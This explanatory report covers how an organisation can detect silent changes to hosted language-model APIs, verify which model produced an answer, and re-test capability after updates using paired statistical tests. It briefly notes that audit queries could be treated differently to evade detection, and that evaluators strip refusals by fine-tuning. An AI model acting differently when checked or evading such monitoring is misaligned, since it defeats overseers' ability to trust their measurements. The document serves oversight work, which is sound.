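Some providers return each answer with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses only these log-probabilities. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. One short request therefore yields several precise numbers rather than only a single word.

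The numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers up, and so how they round them. The test therefore compares averages over several requests:

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ(old) − āᵢ(new)|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared in either batch, and āᵢ is the average log-probability of token i. If a response leaves out a token that other responses include, the method assigns it the lowest log-probability in that response.

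Suppose three tokens had average log-probabilities of −0.20, −2.10 and −3.00 in January, and −0.26, −1.95 and −3.30 in June. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.30, so S = 0.51 / 3 = 0.17. This means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 1.19, up or down.

A permutation test shows whether 0.17 is more than chance would produce. If the agency has 24 responses from each month, it pools all 48, divides them at random into two groups of 24, and recalculates S. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the model is unchanged, the labels "January" and "June" are arbitrary, and the real division should give a value of S similar to those from the random divisions. If only four of the 1,000 random divisions give 0.17 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the agency can reject the hypothesis that the model is unchanged.

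How strongly an S of 0.17 suggests a change depends on the noise. If a token's log-probability usually varies by about 0.05 between requests, an unchanged model would typically give an S of about 0.01, so 0.17 would be overwhelming evidence of a change. If it usually varies by 0.5, an unchanged model would typically give an S of about 0.11, so noise could easily explain 0.17.

### Accuracy, cost and the difficulty with adapters

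To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues took five open models with up to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. The table gives each method's accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the yearly cost of sending every prompt once an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the tester collects | Accuracy | Cost per year |
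|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark questions | Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Model equality testing did worse here than in its own evaluation because many of the altered versions differed only slightly from the originals. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example.

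Training with a LoRA adapter, which changed the model much less than ordinary fine-tuning did, was the hardest change for every method to detect. In the smallest model, ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as adapter training after one step, and about 250 times as far after 256 steps. An adapter can change the weights only in the few directions its thin matrices allow, so it usually makes a smaller change from the same data.

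Detection may be easier in practice, because the benchmark used a very low learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment at each training step. Zhu and colleagues used larger adapters and a learning rate 100 times as high, and detected the training easily. Still, a provider that hosts customers' adapters could make an update to one of them that is too small for any outside test to detect.

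### 189 endpoints over four months

In the second half of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints at ten providers, collecting over 1.7 million responses. For each endpoint, they compared each window of 24 responses with the next.

They could not treat every significant result as a change, because an hourly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year on one unchanged endpoint. They therefore reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The shift of 0.17 in the example would not have counted, however small its p-value.

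By this rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. The endpoints' monitoring periods add up to 42.8 years, so the rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes in a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate, they would have had about six, so they were probably more stable than most, at least against large shifts.

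Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real changes, or how many changes the rule missed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model. In another case the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, probably because someone had altered the tokenizer.

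The rule could also miss a gradual release. If a provider moved its traffic to a new model evenly over three days, and the full change measured 1.5 on this scale, neighbouring 24-hour windows would differ by only about 0.5. An approver should therefore compare each week's responses with the original January batch as well as with last week's.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which Chauvin and colleagues argue users would expect to be especially stable. But most of the 189 endpoints served open-weight models, so the figure does not show that open-weight models change more often than closed ones.

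The method works only where the provider returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers, 164 of 710 working endpoints did so. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive. The agency also uses the model through a vendor. If it sends "x" to the provider from its own account, it will miss any change the vendor makes to the system prompt, but if it goes through the vendor's product, it will probably get a polite draft reply and no log-probabilities.

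### Prompts on which two answers tie

Many of the same researchers then got similar sensitivity from ordinary answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents their method, B3IT, which looks for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely.

It depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At a temperature near zero, the software nearly always picks the token with the highest score. If two tokens have scores that differ by a gap g, and no other token comes close, the probability of the higher one at temperature T is:

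p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When two tokens are exactly tied, g is 0 and each appears half the time. Suppose a small update to the model changes g to 0.02. At a temperature of 1, p rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent, and detecting the change would take tens of thousands of answers. At a temperature of 0.01, p rises from 50 to 88 per cent, and a few dozen answers would be enough. If one token had started ahead by 1.0, a change to 1.02 would not be visible at the low temperature, because the model would choose that token every time before and after the update.

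With two candidate tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to p(1 − p)/T², where p is the probability of one token and T is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at a quarter as the temperature falls, so the ratio grows without limit. Otherwise, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than T², and the ratio falls to zero.

Computers store token scores with limited precision, so two very close scores often round to the same number, creating exact ties that would otherwise almost never occur. Small fluctuations caused by other customers' requests then determine which token the model outputs. To find prompts that produce ties, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer.

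On a nine-model extension of the earlier benchmark, B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, using five prompts and three new answers to each. Model equality testing reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88. Using several prompts matters because a single tied prompt is unreliable. Three answers to an evenly tied prompt will all be the same a quarter of the time, even if the model is unchanged.

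The researchers searched for tied prompts on 131 live endpoints at 34 providers and found at least one on 78 per cent of the endpoints. They separately monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, counting a change only if the answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then far from it for at least four. Eight endpoints met that test. One of the eight matched a redirect listed in Together AI's public changelog, from an old Mistral model to an entirely different one on 29 January. Two more may have been related to another redirect in the same changelog, although other companies ran those endpoints.

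Eight changes in 23 days works out to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies used different endpoints and different rules for counting a change, so the higher rate is not evidence that providers now change models more often. The confirmed case matters more than the rate because it shows that the method can catch a real replacement on a commercial service.

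Chauvin and colleagues excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which rules out most of the strongest models. B3IT may also be harder to use on those models. It could not monitor two models whose reasoning the service hid, because the response omitted the first token the model generated. It also needs a low temperature, and some newer models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, no longer let customers set the temperature.

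### What should raise an alarm

These methods are now sensitive enough to detect changes that a customer may not care about, and researchers disagree about whether that is a fault. In their first paper, Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, whether it comes from new weights, a system prompt or a different type of chip. Any of these could break a customer's software or prevent a researcher from repeating an experiment. They set a high alarm level in their live study because of noise, but they still want to know about small changes.

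By contrast, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, argues that a test should raise an alarm only when the answers fall outside the range that an honest hosting company might plausibly produce. Honest companies run the same open-weight model with different temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeating words, often without documenting them. A test that flags all of these differences will raise false alarms about many honest companies.

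They are looking for a provider that answers a small share of requests with a cheaper model. API-TAIL has three steps:

1. It scores each answer by how much more surprising its tokens are to the genuine model than that model's own answers usually are, measured in standard deviations.
2. It finds the temperature at which these scores average out to zero across the whole batch. This removes most of the effect of an honest company's settings, which shift all the answers together.
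3. It counts the answers that still score above 3, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

They set that limit by running the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the most lenient result. The limit was five to eight unusual answers out of 200.

The test was run on 26 endpoints that appeared honest from the companies' documentation and a short check. The worst false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. When 10 per cent of the answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did badly when the substitute was the same model's previous release, served from the developer's own platform. With long answers, it detected that substitution at most 7 per cent of the time, even when the previous release wrote a quarter of the answers. An approver would worry about this kind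 of swap between releases in the same family.

Mei and colleagues also gave the rank test and model equality testing the same tolerance for legitimate settings. Both then failed to detect any of the 10 per cent mixtures. Mei and colleagues made the rival test, but their result is plausible, because a test that measures any difference needs a very high limit before it will ignore all the legitimate ones. However, leaving a common setting out of the legitimate group can cause false alarms. When Mei and colleagues left out the repetition penalties, they falsely flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27 per cent of trials.

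*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lets the tester decide which configurations are acceptable, such as two types of chip, and flags only what falls outside them. This tolerance reduced its sensitivity. For one Qwen model, ordinary differences between two Nvidia chips made it hard to detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1.

API-TAIL suits a customer who wants to know whether a hosting company is running the advertised model. The agency instead wants to know whether the service has changed since January. The answers it collected in January already reflect the provider's settings at the time, so it doesn't need to allow for every setting another company might have chosen. If the service's answers now differ persistently from those, something about the service has changed.

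Some legitimate settings also affect capability. Mei and colleagues count weights reduced to four bits as an honest configuration. Moving from four-bit weights to full precision would probably make the model somewhat more capable, but their test would accept both versions. For re-certification, Chauvin and colleagues' broader rule is the better starting point, provided that an alarm leads to a quick check before any full assessment.

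### Why a difference does not measure capability

None of these distances shows the direction of a change, so an upgrade and the removal of that upgrade would produce the same result. S adds up absolute differences, so it would still be 0.17 if the agency swapped its January and June responses. MMD is also symmetric.

The distance is also a poor guide to how much skill has changed. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap in their accuracy on a set of programming problems. In one comparison, two versions of Llama 3.1 8B were far apart although both solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems. One wrote incorrect programs and the other wrote nonsense such as "simulation" followed by a row of exclamation marks. The missing space on the Mistral endpoint also produced a strong alarm with no change in skill.

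Conversely, a large gain can leave the distance at zero. If the provider relaxed its filter for cybersecurity requests, the log-probabilities for "x" would stay the same, because the filter never blocked that letter. Retained reasoning also has no effect on a one-token conversation. Tests with longer prompts would catch some of these changes, but only if the prompts happened to involve the part of the service that changed.

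Gao and colleagues point out that MMD can detect differences in accuracy if the tester uses it to compare whether each answer passes an automatic check. The tester can then see which version solved more problems. This comparison is much less sensitive to small changes, because it reduces each answer to a pass or a fail, and it covers only the skills in the problem set. It is also a capability test, which takes the agency more care to design than sending "x" every hour.

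The cheap tests cost a few dollars a year or less and are still useful for deciding when to run the expensive one. An inventory cannot provide that trigger for a hosted model. If one of the tests raises an alarm on 3 June, the agency at least knows which replies to look at and what date to ask the provider about.

### Evidence that the provider supplies

A provider could evade all these tests by treating audit queries differently from ordinary ones. A provider that wants to be believed can supply stronger evidence of which model produced an answer.

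Hardware attestation is the simplest kind of verification to use. Some chips can run a program in a protected area, compute a hash of what they have loaded, and sign it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with an approved one. This adds far less computation than a mathematical proof of the whole calculation, but the customer has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. The hash must cover the weights as well as the software that runs them.

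Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) introduced TOPLOC, which relies on someone repeating part of the model's computation. As the model generates an answer, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens and compresses each set into 258 bytes. A 400-token reply would need about 3.4 kilobytes. A checker with the same weights runs the finished answer through the model and compares the values. Large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones, so they match closely even on a different type of chip.

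Checking is much faster than generating because the checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained partly on computers its developers did not control, reports a speed-up of up to 100 times. The developers could also check just a random sample of the work, since contributors did not know which answers would be checked.

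Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or precision in their experiments, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues object that its single threshold misses smaller changes such as quantization. They also point out that it does not check how the software picked the tokens, so a provider could write any text, run it through the right model, and submit matching values.

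Their own method closes that gap by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed, which lets the checker predict nearly every token. In their tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. With 300 tokens of output, they could distinguish a model with four-bit weights from the original almost perfectly. The provider does not have to compute or send anything extra. At temperature zero no seed is needed, so a customer can already check open-weight models this way.

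Both methods require the checker to hold the weights. For a closed model, the agency would need an independent auditor that the provider trusts with the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove that requirement. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves mathematically that an answer came from those weights. Until recently this was impractically slow. In early 2025 Ong and colleagues estimated that an existing system would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, while newer systems prove a whole sequence at once.

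In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, at a cost of 6.4 cents. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without a proof. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and an ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds. If the agency's assistant drafts 1,000 replies a day, proving them all at 6.4 cents each would cost $64 a day. Speed depends heavily on the hardware and the system. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured another prover on an ordinary processor at 57 tokens a minute, for a model less than a hundredth of the size.

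Sable has two drawbacks for an approver. First, it is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. At 1,000 proofs a day, that would take less than three weeks, so the system suits only open-weight models for now. Second, its proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this version's first-choice token differed from the ordinary model's at about 14 per cent of positions, so the agency would have to review a switch to the provable version.

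Anthropic's FlashProve system hides the weights. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve handles an open-weight model with about 400 billion parameters, processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip, and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes. By default it proves only one token in every 1,024, and it does not check random sampling. It is fast enough, and its proofs are small enough, for spot checks on a few replies a day, if a provider agreed to offer them.

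The agency could record a commitment to the hosted model's weights in the inventory's hash field, now marked "unknown". This value would change when the weights do. Like a published hash, it would not reveal changes to the filters, routers or tools around the model.

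## How to re-test a model after a change

An alarm from a detection test shows that the model's answers in June differ from those in January. To learn whether the model can do more, the agency has to give it tasks that can be scored and compare the results with January's. Even a clear rise ends the approval only if the new score exceeds a limit that the approver should have set in advance, such as solving one in five tasks that involve finding flaws in programs.

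Running thorough tests after every alarm would be expensive, so it makes sense to start with cheap checks. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. An agency could easily pay that, but tests for dangerous skills also take up specialists' time.

### Four steps from an alarm to a decision

The agency first confirms the change by repeating the detection test on fresh responses a day or two later, reading the provider's release notes and asking the vendor. If each test has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and the noise on the two days is unrelated, an unchanged endpoint will fail both tests about once in 10,000 times on average. Comparing two hashes is enough to confirm a change to the adapter.

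The second step is to run a short, fixed set of tasks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking or the main documents change. The set covers core workflows and past failures, and checks for problems such as new factual errors and weaker refusals. Because these tasks only show whether a model has got worse, the agency should add tasks that January's model usually failed, to detect gains in the skills the agency worries about.

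If the score on any of those skills rises, the agency moves to full capability tests with strong elicitation, which means giving the model good tools, many attempts and prompts written for the new version. Testers also need a way around the model's refusals. They can fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but they need the provider's help if the model is hosted.

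Finally, if the model stays below the limit, the approver lets the approval stand. If it exceeds the limit only when it has certain tools, the approver can restrict the approval to use without those tools. If no restriction is enough, the approver withdraws the approval.

| Step | Access the agency needs | What staff may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the change | An ordinary account and the responses saved in January | Carry on as before |
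| Run the short task set | The same account and January's result on each task | Carry on, but connect no new tools |
| Run full capability tests | The weights, or a provider or independent tester who can switch off the safeguards | Use the assistant for drafts only, with outgoing mail disconnected |
| Keep, restrict or withdraw | The test results and the authority to change the approval | Follow the new terms |

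Some agencies will be unable to complete the third step because the provider refuses to help. They should treat the skill as unknown and keep the restrictions until someone with better access has tested the model.

### The workload from 50 endpoints

Suspected changes in the four-month study averaged 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an agency with one hosted model would get an alarm about every 14 months, and an organisation watching 50 endpoints would get about 43 a year.

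That figure comes mainly from companies that host open-weight models, so it may not fit an organisation that buys from other providers. OpenAI's endpoints had no suspected changes in 6.9 years of monitoring, but that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.43 a year per endpoint (3 / 6.9, a standard approximation for a 95 per cent bound). Fifty such endpoints could therefore produce anywhere from no alarms to about 22 a year. A more sensitive alarm setting would raise all these numbers.

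Suppose confirming a change takes an hour, running the short set takes half a day and running the full tests takes ten working days. Running the full tests after all 43 alarms would take 430 working days, or roughly a year's work for two people. If the organisation confirms 30 of the alarms and only five of those need full tests after the short set, the total falls to about 70 days, including 50 for the full tests.

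False results from the short set therefore cost more than anything else. If the set covers four skills, 30 runs a year make 120 comparisons. At the 5 per cent level, about six of them would look significant even if no skill had changed. Testing each skill at 1.25 per cent instead would reduce that to one or two, but the organisation would need more tasks to keep the same power.

### How many tasks the short set needs

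Suppose January's model solved 10 per cent of the flaw-finding tasks, and the agency wants to know if a later version solves 20 per cent. If it gives each version a separate set of tasks, the usual formula for the number of tasks per version is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent, n is about 199 tasks per version. Detecting a rise from 10 to only 12 per cent would take about 3,840. The stricter 1.25 per cent level for four skills raises the first figure from 199 to about 283.

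The agency can use far fewer tasks if it gives both versions the same ones. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that tasks on which two versions agree carry no information about which is better. The smallest difference a paired test can reliably detect is therefore about 2.8 × √(d/n), where d is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree and n is the number of tasks. If the new version alone solves 11 per cent of the tasks and the old version alone solves 1 per cent, d is 12 per cent, and about 95 tasks are enough to detect the ten-point rise.

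Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a paired test to check whether compression has damaged a model. They count only the tasks that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and test whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. In one case they attributed an average drop of 0.79 per cent to real damage, with a p-value of 0.000017. An approver can use the same test to check whether an update has improved a model. If June's model newly solves 14 tasks and newly fails 4, a split at least that favourable would occur only 1.5 per cent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

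This only works if the agency recorded January's result on every task. An average score in the approval file is not enough.

The tasks also have to be independent. Running the same few tasks repeatedly makes each result more precise, but it doesn't show how the model does on other tasks. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 36 programming tasks 13 times each. Results on the same task were so alike that the 468 runs were worth only about 38 to 195 independent ones, depending on the model and the measure. Ten versions of one puzzle that differ only in the names used would cause the same problem.

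### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the agency uses two separate sets of 50 tasks. January's model solved 5 and June's solves 9. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 21, so the success rate may have tripled. A reviewer who recorded "no change in capability" would overlook that possibility. With only 50 tasks per version, the test would miss a real doubling from 10 to 20 per cent about seven times in ten. A reviewer who wanted the update approved could also get a non-significant result by running fewer tasks.

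A better test starts with a margin, the largest rise the approver is willing to ignore. The new version passes only if the data rule out a rise larger than that, which is harder to do with a small test.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies this reasoning to claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. In a sample of 16 such claims from papers, model cards and vendors' documents, none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh gives this formula for the number of paired tasks:

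n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

Here d is again the share of tasks on which the versions disagree, and m is the margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed. In the 1,707 comparisons Singh collected, the median disagreement was 12 per cent. At that level, a margin of 5 points needs about 297 tasks, 2 points needs 1,855 and 1 point needs about 7,400.

These figures assume that the true difference is zero. If the new version is really 2 points better, it is only 3 points from the limit of a 5-point margin, and the agency needs about 825 tasks to have the same chance of passing it.

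Singh uses the formula for claims that a model is neither better nor worse than another. The formula is too lenient for such claims, because a truly identical model would pass both sides of the test only about 60 per cent of the time, not 80. The formula is right for an approver who wants to rule out gains, because that requires testing only one side.

The agency can now get three results. If the test shows a rise, the agency goes on to full tests. If the data rule out a rise larger than the margin, the approval stands. If the data do neither, the agency runs more tasks or treats the result as a rise, but it shouldn't count the result as a pass.

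No formula can set the margin. A margin of five points may be fine for summarising letters, but if January's model never broke into a test network, a rise from 0 to 5 per cent could matter a great deal.

### What a stable average can hide

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested five GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI has long since replaced. They used four prompts to have the models label online comments and discussions as toxic or non-toxic, and treated every pair of models as a possible update. Overall, 10.9 per cent of individual answers went from right to wrong. One update raised a prompt's accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, but 1.8 per cent of the answers that had been right became wrong.

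The new errors also clustered in toxic discussions, which made up 42.5 per cent of the set from GitHub, a site for software developers, but 90 per cent of the new errors. Single answers change too often for one change to mean much, and the overall average can hide a change within one group. Ma and colleagues conclude that testers should score groups of similar cases separately and raise an alarm only when a group's score moves past a threshold.

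Their results also show why testers should not rely on January's prompts alone. Between OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions, the simplest prompt's score on one set of comments fell by 9.6 points, while the score for a prompt with two worked examples rose by 5.1. A tester who re-tested with only the simple prompt would have concluded that the model had got worse at the task.

Ma and colleagues scored one answer per comment, so some of the flips were probably noise. To address this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three recent OpenAI models 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They called a question reliably better or worse only if the chance of a correct answer had changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels, the method found almost no reliable changes. The table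 gives three of their nine comparisons.

| Upgrade | Questions | Change in average | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad maths | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |

The maths result should worry an approver most. The new model became reliably better at 9% of the problems even though its average score fell. If those problems had something in common, the model could have gained a skill that an approver would miss by checking only the average for gains.

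Each group needs enough tasks of its own to reveal a change. Splitting 200 tasks into ten groups leaves 20 in each, far too few to detect a doubling from 10 to 20 per cent. The agency would do better to choose three or four skills it cares about and ignore the rest until the full tests.

Scoring rules can also create or hide a change. In Xu and Wu's study, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower when the scorer ignored surface formatting. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting the final answer moved a single model's score on school maths from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent on the same outputs. The agency should therefore freeze the scoring software along with the tasks and save January's full answers, so that it can rescore them if it finds a fault in the rule. After fine-tuning, it should also check that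 the answers are coherent, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that automated judges can label nonsense as harmful.

### Shorter tests and reused questions

Several recent methods make re-testing cheaper, mostly by predicting results instead of measuring them. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two factors account for most of the variation. Its method uses a model's scores on five inexpensive benchmarks to predict its other scores, with a median error of 4.55 points.

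The predictions are accurate enough to decide which tests to run first. Replacing the tests with them is risky, because they assume that skills rise and fall together as they did in earlier models. An adapter trained on working attacks would break that pattern. Half of the predictions also miss by more than 4.55 points, enough to use up most of a 5-point margin.

Leaving out questions has a similar weakness. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions on which two versions are unlikely to disagree, and in one trial they cut a benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the useful questions. That works for a compressed copy of a known model. But a much stronger successor may solve hard questions that no earlier version could, and the shortened test would no longer contain them. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested shortcuts on models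 stronger than the ones used to design the shortcuts. All but one did worse than a random sample of the questions, so a random sample is safer for an approver looking for gains.

At the other extreme, some questions are too easy to show any gain. When Xu and Wu screened popular benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, at most 27 per cent of the sampled questions gave any of the three models a success rate between 10 and 90 per cent.

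The agency can also stop testing early. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) describes tests that end as soon as a difference is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. This requires a method designed for early stopping, because checking an ordinary p-value after every ten tasks and stopping at the first significant one produces false positives far more often than the stated 5 per cent of the time.

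Reusing the same questions for years causes a different problem. If a bad adapter has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the contractor may resubmit until something passes, the chance that a bad adapter gets through within ten attempts is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling the developer only whether each version passed, and dividing one overall allowance for error among all possible sequences of decisions. Reuse often does less damage in practice than theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites a study of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting. When researchers built new versions of two well-known image tests, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the fall to differences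 in the new images.

Contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, is harder for a customer to prevent. Every time the agency sends its tasks to a hosted model, the provider receives a copy. If the provider later trains on them, the score will rise without any gain in skill. In a test for a dangerous skill, the inflated score leads to an unnecessary full test, which wastes time but is safe. In a test of a minimum standard, such as finding deadlines in letters, it could let a bad model pass.

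To check whether a new version was trained on the test tasks, a tester can write 300 tasks, pick 200 at random for regular use and hold back the other 100 until a score rises. Because the split is random, both groups should be equally hard on average. If the new version does much better on the 200 old tasks than on the 100 fresh ones, it was probably trained on the old ones.

### Event triggers and calendar reviews

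Event triggers save effort by limiting re-tests to components that have changed. Calendar reviews also catch changes that left no record and gains from better prompting of the same model. Kapusta and colleagues add a third kind of review, for when someone identifies a possible risk the original assessment did not anticipate. For example, a newly published way to get attack code out of the agency's base model would be a reason to re-test even if every hash matched.

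Calendar reviews are most justified where monitoring is weakest. If an endpoint changes at random, 0.86 times a year on average, it has about a 35 per cent chance of changing at least once in any six months. An agency that could not monitor it but reviewed it every six months would find a changed model at roughly one review in three. A change that left no record would go unexamined for three months on average and six at most.

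Running full tests on a fixed schedule would be wasteful. Testing all 50 endpoints twice a year at ten days each would take 1,000 working days, compared with about 70 for the graded procedure. Running only the short set twice a year would add 50 days. The organisation could reserve scheduled full tests for the few components that would do the most harm if they were more capable than expected. It could also test some components less often than others. The adapter could have a longer interval between tests because the organisation can check its hash every day, while a hosted model that returns no log-probabilities could have a shorter one.

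Scheduled reviews should compare the model with both the originally approved version and the last version tested. If four updates each add 4 points, each could pass a 5-point margin even though the total change is 16 points.

### Security fixes that cannot wait

Slow re-approval can leave an organisation exposed. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the text-extraction library, ten days of testing prolongs the risk by ten days, and the old version's flaw is a more certain danger than an unknown capability gain in the new version. Engineers will learn to bypass an approval process that ignores this.

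The objection about delay applies mainly to components that the agency installs itself. A hosted model's new version is usually already answering letters when the agency notices the change, so re-testing delays nothing unless the agency stops using the service in the meantime.

For the library and the adapter, the agency can give provisional approval. It installs the fix the same day, keeps the component's permissions as narrow as it can, and runs the short checks within a set period, say two weeks. If the checks aren't finished by then, the approval lapses, so that provisional approvals don't become permanent. The vendor should also name the flaw and keep the fix separate from new features. A release that repairs one bug and also replaces the summarising model doesn't count as a security fix under this rule, and the agency should ask for the repair separately.

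Installing an update immediately is also risky, as LiteLLM's malicious releases showed. The agency can reduce this risk by using the fast route only for flaws that a source other than the vendor has confirmed.

If the checks go badly, the agency can roll back to the earlier version. This suits an adapter that proves too capable or too careless, since the January file still has its approved hash. Rolling back works much less well for a security fix, because the old library still has the flaw. The agency would do better to keep the new version and cut off its network access, or to stop using the component temporarily.

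Returning to an earlier model version can also lower quality. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured this for models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of the older model's correct judgments, while moving back lost 21.8 per cent of the newer one's. Caseworkers who relied on the better version would need a warning before the switch.

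A customer can roll back a hosted model only while the provider still offers the old version. The agency should therefore approve a second model in advance, from a different provider if possible, and run the short set on it at the same intervals. Without a second model, staff would have to write the replies themselves once approval is withdrawn, so a manager with a backlog of letters will be reluctant to withdraw it.
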